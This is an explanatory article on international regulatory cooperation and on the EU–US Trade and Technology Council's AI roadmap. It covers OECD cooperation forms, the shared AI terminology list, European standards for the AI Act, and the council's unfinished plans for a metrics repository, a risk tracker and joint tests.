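# International regulatory cooperation and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council's work on AI

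## How governments cooperate on regulation, and what the EU–US council was

International regulatory cooperation (IRC) is joint work by governments on rules that each would otherwise write and enforce alone. It ranges from two officials comparing drafts to two countries adopting the same law. Governments have done it for decades with chemicals, food, medicines and electrical goods. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum that the European Union and the United States launched in June 2021, tried it with artificial intelligence, mainly through a joint roadmap of December 2022.

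The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defined international regulatory cooperation (IRC) in 2013. Its 2021 chapter *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* repeats the definition: "any agreement or organisational arrangement, formal or informal, between countries" that promotes cooperation in the "design, monitoring, enforcement, or ex post management of regulation". Ex post management means reviewing and fixing a rule after it takes effect.

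The OECD defines international regulatory cooperation (IRC) very broadly. It includes non-binding memoranda between two agencies and joint work on enforcement. Enforcement matters because firms can still face problems when two countries' rules match but their enforcement procedures differ, as Canada and the US found in their own regulatory council. The definition even covers steps that one country takes by itself, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's decision in April 2020 to let health workers use masks that met other countries' requirements. It excludes development aid and project funding. Almost any meeting of regulators about future rules would qualify, so the depth of an arrangement matters more than whether it counts as IRC.

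The OECD gives international regulatory cooperation (IRC) three aims. The first is regulatory effectiveness, because some problems cross borders and no country can solve them alone. For example, governments that joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controls by more than 97%. The second is economic efficiency, which means avoiding the costs that needless differences between rules impose on trade. Many differences do serve a purpose, and the WTO and OECD's *Facilitating trade through regulatory cooperation* lists some of the legitimate reasons for them, including income, climate, legal tradition and attitudes to risk. The third is administrative efficiency. Regulators save money by pooling evidence and expertise, as medicines agencies in the EU do when each automatically accepts the others' inspection results.

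### Five forms, and what each costs a government

The OECD's 2013 report *International Regulatory Co-operation*, the source of the definition, distinguishes eleven mechanisms. They overlap, and governments often use several at once, but five forms illustrate the range.

In the shallowest form of cooperation, regulators tell each other what they plan to regulate, what evidence they have, and what worries them. This takes staff time but doesn't limit either side's sovereignty, since each can ignore what it hears. It may still change rules. The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) uses game theory to model countries that regulate the same product. In the model, regulators who know each other's preferences move their rules closer even without negotiating, because each can see which differences would hurt its own trade.

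Governments can also build on an international standard, a voluntary technical document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Agreements under the World Trade Organization (WTO) strongly encourage members to base their product rules on such standards. A government may still depart from a standard, though the OECD's *Best Practice Principles on International Regulatory Co-operation* advises it to document why. A country that wants standards to suit its conditions has to keep sending people to the committees where experts draft them.

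With mutual recognition of test results, each side keeps its own rules and accepts the other side's laboratories as competent to test against them. A European laboratory can then certify a European product for the American market under American requirements. The EU and the US concluded such an agreement in 1998. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it covered six sectors, including telecommunications, medical devices and recreational craft. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* states that neither party accepts the other's standards or technical regulations by signing it. Each government gives up control over who does the testing, and its regulators must stay in touch with the other side's for as long as the agreement runs.

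Mutual recognition of the rules themselves goes much further. Each country keeps its own rules but allows products that are lawful in the other to be sold without changes. Few governments have agreed to this. The OECD names the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and some narrow cases such as organic food between the EU and the US. In the OECD's *Regulatory Co-operation for an Interdependent World* (1994), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that recognition suits rules meant to give buyers information they lack, but fails where the harm itself crosses the border, as pollution does. He thought countries need a common rule for such harms.

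Harmonisation means that two or more jurisdictions adopt the same rule. It removes the differences between their rules, but it is also the form of cooperation in which governments give up the most sovereignty. In the extreme case, a national administration stops writing rules and only transposes those made elsewhere into national law. A single rule may also suit some countries badly, and it leaves less room to experiment. Enforcement can still differ. Joint institutions make EU directives, but each member state writes them into its own law and enforces them itself. The OECD's 2013 report found that governments were shifting away from complete harmonisation towards more flexible arrangements, perhaps for these reasons.

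### Chemical testing, where someone has counted the savings

There is little evidence on what international regulatory cooperation achieves. Chemical safety is the exception, and the OECD calls it a rare case in which anyone has quantified both the benefits and the costs.

The safety tests required for a new pesticide cost about EUR 21.5 million, and a company selling it in several regions could have to pay for many of them several times. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, which dates from a 1981 decision, exists to prevent that. If a laboratory in one participating country follows the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, every other participating country must accept the data. By 2020, seven countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, had joined in full, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*.

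The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme as a whole produces net savings of more than EUR 309 million a year. It saves about EUR 318 million and costs governments and the secretariat EUR 8.4 million. Nearly all of the savings come from avoiding repeat tests.

The largest saving, on new pesticides, shows how the OECD calculated the total. Testing eleven new pesticides once costs EUR 236.5 million. Companies sell each one in 3.5 regions on average, which leaves 2.5 regions that might demand fresh tests. The OECD estimated from its industry surveys that, without the programme, each of those regions would refuse 35% of the data. The saving is then 236.5 × 2.5 × 0.35, or about EUR 207 million. This result is proportional to the refusal rate, which is a guess about a world without MAD, and a rate of 10% would reduce the saving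 to EUR 59 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative because it doubts that countries would accept so much data from methods other than their own. That seems reasonable, although the OECD runs the programme and its estimate rests partly on answers from industries that benefit from it. Even EUR 59 million from pesticides alone would be about seven times what the entire programme costs, and it is hard to find an assumption under which MAD would cost more than it saves.

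Cooperation on chemical testing was easier than in many other fields. The same substances are sold everywhere, so duplicating tests is wasteful. The work is mostly science, and laboratories can share a method. OECD members already assessed chemicals in broadly similar ways, and they could bind themselves legally through decisions of the OECD's council. They also gave up little, because a government has to accept the data but still makes its own assessment of the chemical. In 1994, the OECD's secretariat looked back on the 84 test guidelines adopted by then and also credited personal contacts over many years and a process that the participants drove themselves, without fixed targets.

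### What divergent rules cost one firm

When countries' rules differ, firms that trade across borders face three kinds of cost. The OECD calls them information costs (finding out what the rules are), specification costs (adapting the product to them) and conformity assessment costs (proving that the product complies).

A small company in Ohio might sell software for ranking job applicants both at home and in the EU. Two documents matter to it, the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The appendix to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) describes drafts of both. The EU AI Act, proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024, is a binding law whose duties depend on the level of risk. It classes AI for employment decisions as high-risk, so the company must meet requirements on risk management,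 data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and pass a conformity assessment before selling the software in the EU. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance that helps organisations in any sector identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST did not write it as a compliance mechanism, and it does not replace any existing law.

The company's information costs start with paying a lawyer to work out that a ranking tool counts as high-risk in Europe and what the company must do as a result. These costs are about the same whether the company has three European customers or three thousand, so they weigh most on small firms. Specification costs come next, perhaps for better records of the training data and a screen where a recruiter can overrule the ranking. Then the company has to show that the tool meets the requirements. Depending on the type of system, either the provider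 checks this internally or an outside certification body does.

Each form of cooperation would lower a different part of this bill.

- Information exchange between regulators does little for the company at first. If the two governments also publish what they learn in a form that firms can use, its information costs fall. If the regulators go on to write more similar rules, it avoids some specification costs later.
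- A shared international standard, say on risk management, would let it build one process and one set of documents for both markets. That lowers specification costs, and a common test method lowers the cost of proof too.
- Recognition of test results lowers conformity assessment costs only. An American laboratory could certify the tool for Europe, but the company would still have to know the European rules and build to them. Where the law allows an internal check there is no outside certificate to recognise, and the saving may be close to nothing.
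- Recognition of rules would remove most of the specification and conformity costs, since a tool that was lawful in Ohio would be lawful in Lyon.
- Harmonisation lowers all three, apart from whatever differences remain in enforcement.

In the fourth case, the EU can accept American rules as equivalent only if those rules exist and aim at the same result. A voluntary framework contains no binding rules for the EU to recognise.

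The costs also fall mostly on one side's exporters. The OECD separates rules that are merely different, such as two sizes of tin can, from rules that differ in strictness. Merely different rules impose costs on exporters from both sides, but when one side is stricter, only exporters from the laxer side have to adapt. AI looks closer to the second case, at least where the AI Act imposes a duty that American law does not. The Ohio company would pay to enter Europe, while a French rival that already complies with the AI Act would pay much less to enter the US. The two governments therefore had unequal reasons to want the gap closed, and probably different ideas about which of them should change its rules.

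### When cooperation works

The OECD expresses the trade-off a government faces as W = D − T, where W is the net welfare from a rule, D is the rule's domestic effect, and T is the loss from trade costs that arise because the partner's rule is different. The domestic effect is the direct benefit the rule was made for plus its other effects on the home market (D = RB + ME). For a hiring tool, RB would be the discrimination avoided, and ME would include what vendors and employers spend on compliance. Moving towards the partner's rule makes sense as long as T shrinks by more than D does. If the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to require an outside certificate, there may be no sensible halfway point, and both sides may do best to keep the rules they have. The model leaves out the cost of running the cooperation, which can be considerable in practice.

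In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) reviewed mutual recognition agreements among OECD countries, with the EU–US agreement of 1998 as one of their case studies. According to the OECD's summary, they concluded that such agreements work only where the underlying rules differ little, often because a strong international standard already exists, and where the regulators have a high degree of trust in each other's systems. Recognition is therefore less of an alternative to convergence than it first appears, because it requires a fair amount of convergence beforehand.

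The OECD also hypothesizes that cooperation is easier between a large economy and a small one, because it is clear which one sets the rules and which one adopts them. When two economies are similar in size, neither has much reason to yield, and an international instrument can help by giving them a common reference point that belongs to neither. This hypothesis comes from an unpublished working paper, so it deserves less confidence than the finding on recognition agreements, but it is consistent with the 2016 model, in which the smaller country usually changes its rules more.

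Finally, cooperation depends on timing, because changing established rules takes money and political effort that governments can avoid by cooperating while they are still drafting the rules. The OECD therefore sees the most promise in new fields such as emerging technologies.

By these tests, the EU and the US had mixed prospects for cooperating on AI. Their economies are of similar size, and the EU was writing a binding law while the US was writing voluntary guidance. But both texts were still drafts in 2022, and international bodies were already working on AI standards that might serve as the anchor.

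### The Trade and Technology Council

The TTC had several predecessors. Chatham House, a London policy institute, lists the New Transatlantic Agenda of 1995, the Transatlantic Economic Partnership of 1998 and the Transatlantic Economic Council of 2007, which led to the most ambitious attempt, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). TTIP was to be a full treaty, with chapters on market access and regulatory cooperation. Negotiations began in 2013 and had produced no agreement after more than three years, but officials made progress on simplifying some technical regulations and got to know one another.

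The EU proposed something lighter in December 2020, and the two sides announced the TTC at their Brussels summit in June 2021. The US trade representative and the secretaries of commerce and state led it for the United States, and the commissioners for trade and competition led it for the EU. Ten working groups, each led by officials from both sides, did the detailed work on subjects including technology standards, supply chains, export controls and investment screening. Ministers met six times, first in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and last in April 2024.

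The EU and US chose to make the council's agreements non-binding, a decision that *Setting the tone* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2022) traces partly to the failure of TTIP. Without a treaty, the European Commission needed no negotiating mandate or ratification, so it could act quickly, with only limited roles for the member states and the European Parliament. From the first meeting, both sides stressed that the council would not affect their regulatory autonomy. They also left several of their worst disputes to separate talks: data transfers, competition policy and the subsidies in the US Inflation Reduction Act.

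Chatham House noted at the time that a forum as light as the TTC is poorly suited to trading a concession in one area for a gain in another, and that neither side can enforce what it agrees. Trading across issues and reliable commitments are two of the things that the OECD's 2016 model relies on for the larger gains from cooperation. In the model, negotiation works better than just exchanging information only if each side can count on the other to keep its word, and for that the TTC had little more than trust. Negotiating several issues together improves the result further.

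The Trade and Technology Council's AI roadmap fits this design. The EU and the US announced in May 2022 that they would write it, and they issued it at their third ministerial meeting that December. It sets out three areas of work: shared terminology, international standards and tools for trustworthy AI, and the monitoring and measurement of AI risks. Of the forms of cooperation described above, it includes information exchange and support for international standards. It contains no plan for recognising each other's tests or rules, or for creating a common rule.

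The two governments acknowledged that they might hold different views on who should assess risk, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. The roadmap leaves these choices to each side. Its activities are meant to be compatible with each side's own legislation, and even the planned shared collection of metrics "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". The roadmap uses the verbs "intend", "aim" and "expect" throughout, and its short-term and long-term objectives have no dates. The first short-term task was to set up an expert group for each of the three areas.

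## The shared list of AI terms

The AI Roadmap's first area of work was vocabulary, because if American and European regulators mean different things by "robust", a test that satisfies one is of little use to the other. The council's experts published their definitions in the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, first in May 2023 and then in a second edition in April 2024. The 2023 edition defines 65 terms and lists another 41 as pending. The 2024 edition amends 24 of the definitions and adds 13 terms.

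The list has no legal force. The experts expected shared terms to improve legal certainty and lower compliance costs. They did not aim for complete harmonisation and accepted that the two legal systems might sometimes need different definitions.

### How the experts wrote the definitions

The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance EU–US cooperation. They then looked for existing definitions in official documents, standards and academic literature, and set an EU definition and a US definition side by side in a table, with another column for the "final definition" and its source. The terms fall into five clusters: AI lifecycle, measurement, technical system attributes, governance, and trustworthy.

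For some terms the experts adopted one side's text, for others they combined the two, and for the rest they wrote their own. "Profiling" was easy to define because both columns quote the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The texts in the EU and US columns are often not official positions. For example, the EU definition of "chatbot" comes from the Oxford English Dictionary, and the US definition of "reinforcement learning" comes from a glossary in the journal *Science*.

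The EU column is empty in about twenty entries. Five of the six measurement terms, including "test" and "verification", come from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with no European text beside them. In those cases the Europeans seem to have accepted an American glossary, and the two sides probably had little to negotiate.

The second edition names six experts: three from NIST, one from the European Commission, one from the Brussels think tank CEPS, and one from InTouchAI.EU. The definition of "socio-technical system" comes from a book by Gry Hasselbalch, one of the six. A group this small can agree on wording quickly, but it can't require legislatures to use it.

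### Trustworthy, safe and reliable

The EU text on "trustworthy AI" comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. Under that text, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Under the US text, from the NIST AI RMF, a trustworthy system gives valid results reliably, is safe, and can resist attacks and recover from them. It is also transparent and protects privacy, people can explain and interpret its outputs, someone is accountable for it, and its developers keep harmful bias in check so that it treats people fairly.

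The final definition contains the three European components, followed by the American list of characteristics and an EU sentence that extends trustworthiness to the people and processes around the system. Neither side gave anything up, and the experts did not explain how the two halves fit together. Lawfulness appears only in the European half, while robustness overlaps with several of the American characteristics. A company checking its software against the definition would have to work through both halves. In 2024 the experts added a sentence about human rights and democratic values, but it did not resolve this problem.

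The experts had to choose between two definitions of "safety". The EU column describes AI safety as reducing the risk of accidents, such as harmful behaviour that emerges when developers specify the wrong objective or make mistakes in training. The US column quotes an ISO/IEC specification, under which an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The experts adopted the ISO/IEC text. It defines safety by the outcome, so it also covers a system that injures someone even though its developers made no mistake. It doesn't mention discrimination, so a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women would be biased according to the list, but not unsafe.

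The experts chose the EU definition of "reliability". The US definition came from an OECD glossary of statistics, where reliability means that first estimates turn out close to later ones. Under the EU definition, a system is reliable if it behaves as expected, even on inputs unlike those in its training and testing. This is clearly the better definition for AI, and the Americans gave up little by accepting it, since theirs was only a line from a statistical glossary. The EU definition doesn't specify how often a system must behave as expected, which a regulator would need to decide before testing for reliability.

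### "AI system" and the OECD

The term "AI system" matters most in law, because the EU AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. In 2023 the experts left the term "artificial intelligence" pending. OECD countries then approved a new definition of "AI system" (on 8 November 2023, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*). The experts copied that definition into the second edition.

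The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and the system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The OECD explained that the earlier version mentioned only "human-defined" objectives, but that a system can also acquire objectives through training. The definition includes the word "content" to make clear that it covers generative AI.

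Article 3(1) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, has almost the same wording as the OECD definition. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy in the definition itself, while the OECD covers it in a separate sentence, which notes that systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. Under the Act, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". The EU kept the phrase "operate with varying levels", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

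The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a necessary condition and adaptiveness as optional. A program that people operate entirely by hand therefore falls outside the Act. The OECD definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, but this difference probably matters little in practice. The guidelines link autonomy to inference, so a system that produces an output nobody specified exactly is already autonomous enough to meet the condition.

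The EU and the US could differ more in how they interpret the terms than in how they word them. The guidelines also exclude some systems that can infer only in a narrow way, such as those that merely speed up well-established optimisation methods. They aren't binding even in the EU, where the Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, and no American agency has to follow them.

The EU and the US converged on a definition of "AI system" mostly through the OECD. Recital 12, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". The OECD revised its own definition partly to align it with rule-making in the EU and Japan, so the OECD and the EU probably influenced each other. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, a month before the definition appeared in the council's list.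 By then the council was recording an agreement that governments had reached elsewhere. Its meetings may have helped American and European officials to agree at the OECD, but neither edition of the list contains evidence of this.

### Risk, harm and the other pending terms

The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council had named nine terms in the roadmap that needed compatible definitions. The two editions treat them as follows.

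| Term in the AI Roadmap | First edition (2023) | Second edition (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Defined | Amended |
| Bias | Defined | Amended |
| Robustness | Defined | Unchanged |
| Safety | Defined | Unchanged |
| Security | Defined | Unchanged |
| Risk | Pending | Still undefined |
| Harm | Pending | Still undefined |
| Risk threshold | Absent | Absent |
| Interpretability | Absent | Absent |

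When the European Commission invited comments on the first edition, it described the 65 terms as essential to understanding risk-based approaches to AI, but "risk" was not among them. The roadmap stressed the need for a shared understanding of risk management, risk tolerances and risk perception, but neither edition defines those terms.

The experts classed a term as pending if a legislative or other official process had fixed its definition or was still settling it. They left these terms out to avoid interfering. This was reasonable in May 2023, when the AI Act was still before the EU's legislators. If a few officials and outside experts had agreed key definitions with a foreign government, it could have looked like pressure on those legislators. The definitions might also have gone out of date quickly. "User" is on the pending list, for instance, but the final Act defines "deployer" instead.

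The exclusions can be criticised for removing most of the terms on which legal duties depend. Article 3 of the Act defines 16 of the 41 pending terms under the same name, including "provider", "importer", "risk" and "substantial modification". The first edition covers only two of the 68 terms Article 3 defines, "input data" and "profiling". The list's governance cluster has two entries, "auditability" and "standard".

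The Ohio company with the hiring software, for example, needs to know whether it is the "provider" of its tool, and whether retraining the tool counts as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as an unplanned change that affects compliance. The list doesn't help with either question, and the company doesn't need a government to explain what a neural network is.

By excluding the contested terms while the AI Act was still a draft, the experts also missed an opportunity to influence its definitions. Once the Act was final, the council could copy them but had little chance of changing them.

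The experts also applied their rule inconsistently. They took the definition of "input data" from the draft AI Act, and the final Act has the same wording. They put "validation" on both lists, once with a definition and once as pending. They could probably have printed other draft EU definitions next to American ones, with a warning that the EU might still change its wording. That would have shown firms where the two sides differed without committing either side.

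The list is more useful for words that the Act relies on but doesn't define. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but the definitions of accuracy and robustness are in the list, not in Article 3. Someone writing a technical standard to support the Act could have started from the list's definitions.

In 2024 the experts agreed on definitions for four of the pending terms. They credited the definitions of "AI system" and "life cycle of an AI system" to the OECD, and those of "training data" and "deep fake" to the AI Act. The other 37 pending terms, including "risk" and "harm", still had no entry.

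For "risk", the original reason for waiting had become weak because both sides had a text to compare, as the method required. The experts were already using the Act as a source, and Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The second edition's bibliography includes a note on where to find a definition of risk in NIST's framework. "Harm" was harder, because Article 3 uses the word to define risk without defining harm.

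### What the consultation showed

The European Commission and NIST collected comments on the first edition from 27 October to 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The experts began their analysis by setting aside comments about pending terms, so the results could not show how many people wanted a definition of "risk".

The remaining comments concerned 41 of the 65 terms. The experts amended 24 of these and left 17 unchanged. Some of the changes were clear improvements. In 2023 the entries for "AI bias" and "harmful bias" overlapped, and the definition of AI bias described only harmful bias. In 2024 the experts defined "bias" as an AI system's differential treatment of groups, and "harmful bias" as bias with negative effects, such as unfair outcomes. The new definitions let a regulator discuss a statistical difference between groups before deciding whether it is unfair.

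Nobody commented on the other 24 terms. This is weak evidence of agreement, although the experts called it "evidence of an emerging consensus". People may have skipped a term because they agreed with the definition, but also because they didn't care about it or had only four weeks. If silence counts as agreement, comments should presumably count as some disagreement, and people commented on 63% of the terms.

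Chance alone could also explain a number like 24. If each of the 34 contributors had picked two of the 65 terms at random, the probability that none of them picked a given term would be (63/65)^34, or about 0.35, and roughly 22 terms would have received no comments. Real contributors don't pick at random, and some surely commented on more than two terms. Still, with so few contributions, many terms would have received no comments whether or not people agreed with them.

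### Later use of the list

Use of the definitions by other people would be better evidence of consensus. No known law, standard or official guidance document cites the list. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement* recorded the release of the draft in May 2023, but that is only an entry in a policy tracker. Any exception is perhaps most likely to be in NIST's later publications, since half of the named experts worked there. An agency can also reuse a definition without citing its source.

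European bodies have used other vocabularies. The European Commission drew on the OECD's March 2024 explanatory memorandum and the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI to interpret "AI system". The European standards body CEN is drafting a standard on the subject that the list was meant to serve, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) specifies its own terminology.

One likely reason is that the list offered standards writers little they couldn't get elsewhere. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) became a European standard in June 2023, a month after the list's first edition came out. The council's experts had copied several definitions from a draft of the standard, including those of "supervised learning" and "model training". Anyone can take those definitions directly from the standard, which has a formal status the list never had.

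## Standards, measurement tools and the evaluation of risk

The EU and the US formed three expert groups under the AI Roadmap. One worked on the glossary, one on standards and tools, and one on AI risks. The last two were to produce a survey of international AI standards, a public repository of metrics and methods, a tracker of AI risks, and tests whose results both sides could use. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024) lists the council's key deliverables meeting by meeting and includes none of these four. Nobody seems to have published them elsewhere either.

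Ministers issued joint statements on the work in May 2023 and April 2024. They planned none for their January 2024 meeting, according to Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, towards further work rather than announcements*. The American co-chairs noted progress on the roadmap but named no completed work in the White House's *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial Meeting* (2024). The European account of that meeting, which the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY carried, mentions only the G7's voluntary code of conduct and further cooperation on AI governance.

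The table shows what ministers wrote about each promise in two White House texts titled *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023, 2024).

| Promise in the AI Roadmap | May 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of standards | Experts had "mapped" each side's involvement | No mention |
| Repository of metrics and methods | No mention, only further "progress" on tools | No mention |
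| Risk tracker | Both sides intended to develop a catalogue of risks | No mention |
| Interoperable tests | No mention | New dialogue between two institutes, with benchmarks among its topics |

### International standards

The experts had to survey which international AI standards mattered to either side and how much each side contributed to writing them. They would then choose some for cooperation, starting with those on trustworthiness, bias and risk management. The two sides also planned to look for gaps in the international work, cooperate on research needed for future standards, and encourage more of their own experts to join the standards committees.

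By May 2023 the experts had done the mapping. Digital Policy Alert recorded it as a published report, but the ministers mentioned no publication and no such report is known, so it probably stayed internal. The EU and US did publish a similar comparison for digital identity, covering definitions, assurance levels and references to international standards in NIST's guidelines and the EU's regulation. For AI, outsiders can't tell which standards, if any, the experts chose.

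In May 2022 officials also set up the Strategic Standardisation Information mechanism to follow developments in international standards bodies and coordinate their positions there. In April 2024 ministers listed results of their cooperation on standards, including charging systems for heavy vehicles, plastics recycling and 3D printing, but no AI standard. The analyst Hodan Omaar, in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, had called standards "a key litmus test" of whether the council could deliver meaningful cooperation. The council has no public result on AI standards, though officials may have coordinated in private.

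The council never planned to write standards. The European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1*, a one-page report on a meeting with stakeholders, summarises the officials' position as "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards". Committees of experts sent by national standards bodies write international standards, and the roadmap gives governments only a "convening role" in bringing those experts together. A separate transatlantic standard would also have competed with the international ones, which both sides had promised to support and use under WTO principles.

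The EU and the US can use the same international standard without agreeing on whether companies must follow it, because a standard has no legal force of its own. The EU can use it to support a law, while an American agency can recommend it in voluntary guidance.

ISO/IEC published the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, one of the glossary's sources, in July 2022, and CEN approved it for Europe the next year "without any modification". Standards bodies in 34 European countries, including some outside the EU, then had until December 2023 to adopt the identical text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. French and American engineers can therefore work from the same definitions without their governments having had to negotiate them with each other.

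Agreement on ISO/IEC 22989 was comparatively easy to reach because the standard only defines terms and describes concepts. It is harder to agree on a standard that sets requirements for products, particularly if following it has legal consequences.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU AI Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. In May 2023, the same month ministers announced the mapping, the European Commission asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC to write those standards.

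These standards can carry legal weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Companies may still choose to prove compliance in another way.

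The work ran late, and its deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU document. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed it up. If a draft received enough support in the enquiry, when national members and stakeholders comment, the two bodies would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

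EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and its Official Journal reference took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN sent the draft on risk management out for enquiry only in May 2026, and the draft on cybersecurity reached the same stage that month. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) forecasts that the cybersecurity standard will be published in January 2027.

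EN 18286 is a European text rather than one adopted from ISO/IEC, and the standards expert Adam Leon Smith calls it "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), it covers monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents and consultation on fundamental rights. The AI Act also addresses these subjects, and countries without such a law have little reason to put them in an international standard in the form the EU needs, which suggests why the Europeans wanted their own text.

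The split is only partial. Smith mentions that another draft in the European programme, 24970, is also an ISO/IEC text. EN 18286 explains how it corresponds to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. If the Ohio company with the hiring software already follows ISO/IEC 42001, it can see which procedures it can reuse and which it needs to add. That saves it some of the specification costs, but it still has to meet a European standard that isn't required in its home market.

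American influence is also weaker in the European process. The United States can send experts to ISO/IEC committees as a full participant, but it has no national member in CEN or CENELEC. Omaar complained in 2022 that European standards-setting had excluded experts from foreign firms that had long contributed to it. The roadmap proposed using international standards as a basis for regional ones "as appropriate", which left the EU free to write its own. This was probably unavoidable once the EU had decided to make standards a route to compliance with a law the US had no plans to copy.

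### The repository of metrics and methods

The repository was to be a public website where developers could look up ways to measure whether an AI system was trustworthy and methods and tools for managing its risks. The experts would first agree on how to select and revise entries, then add metrics and keep the collection up to date. The EU and US also expected to support studies of existing tools to show where their approaches overlapped and what was missing.

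Officials already treated the repository as a longer-term project when they presented the roadmap to stakeholders, and neither later joint statement mentions it. The roadmap suggested that the repository "could augment the ongoing OECD efforts in the area". The OECD runs a public catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, so a separate transatlantic site might have added little. But no known document records that the council's experts handed their work to the OECD, so it is unclear whether the repository was absorbed into the OECD's work.

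NIST now runs an online collection close to what the roadmap described, though as an American project. Each entry gives a metric or test method, a definition, references and often software. Anyone can submit an entry through a public review. NIST labels the entries by the characteristics in its own AI RMF, such as "Fair" or "Secure & Resilient", rather than by the requirements of the AI Act.

One entry, conditional statistical parity, would be useful for the hiring tool. It requires that

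P(Ŷ | X = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ | X = 1, A = 1),

where Ŷ is a positive outcome, X is a relevant feature and A is the group a person belongs to. For the hiring tool, Ŷ could mean being shortlisted, X = 1 having the required qualification, and A being a man or a woman. If the tool shortlists 40% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, it fails the test by ten percentage points. The formula doesn't settle whether a gap of that size is unlawful, or whether one qualification is enough to make two applicants comparable.

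A joint repository could have shown the company that American and European officials both considered this metric suitable for hiring software. NIST's collection can't show that, and NIST states that including a method does not mean endorsing it. Even a joint listing would have had limited value, because it would not have bound either side's regulators, and the company could have passed every test in the repository and still failed a European assessment.

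### The risk tracker

The tracker was to sort AI risks by context and use, based on data about actual incidents and harms. Known risks would form a baseline to help experts notice new ones, including those that arise when several AI systems interact. The experts first had to work out the objectives and a method, perhaps after a trial run at sorting incidents into categories. Later they would use the incident data to design benchmarks and forecast risks.

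Such a tracker could have helped regulators even if their laws stayed different. If several European employers had reported that a type of hiring software rejected applicants with career gaps, American officials could have looked for the same fault at home. The two sides would have needed to record incidents in the same way to avoid mistaking one fault for two or counting one incident twice.

In May 2023 ministers announced a "catalogue of existing and emergent risks", which would include those from generative AI. This already sounds less ambitious than a tracker, since experts can write a catalogue once without having to keep adding data. The April 2024 joint statement did not mention the catalogue and included only "potential risks" as a subject for the new dialogue between the two institutes.

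The EU and US seem to have dropped the tracker, or at least not to have finished it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from press reports, does part of the same job for a wider group of countries. As with the repository, the EU and US may have decided that the OECD was the better place for the work, but they didn't announce this.

### Tests and the dialogue between two institutes

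The tests were the roadmap's most ambitious promise, because the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council noted that evaluations could also serve as "compliance tests". Its experts recognised that accuracy alone does not show whether a system is acceptable to deploy. A program that sorts a company's mail and one that ranks job applicants might both be right nine times in ten, but the second program's mistakes deny people interviews. Joint tests would therefore have to measure other aspects of trustworthiness and consider where a system operates.

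EU and US regulators would have to agree on what to measure and how before they could accept the same test result. They would also need to trust whoever ran the test, as they do under a mutual recognition agreement. Each could then set its own pass mark. The roadmap dealt mainly with measurement, and the council is not known to have published a joint test or benchmark.

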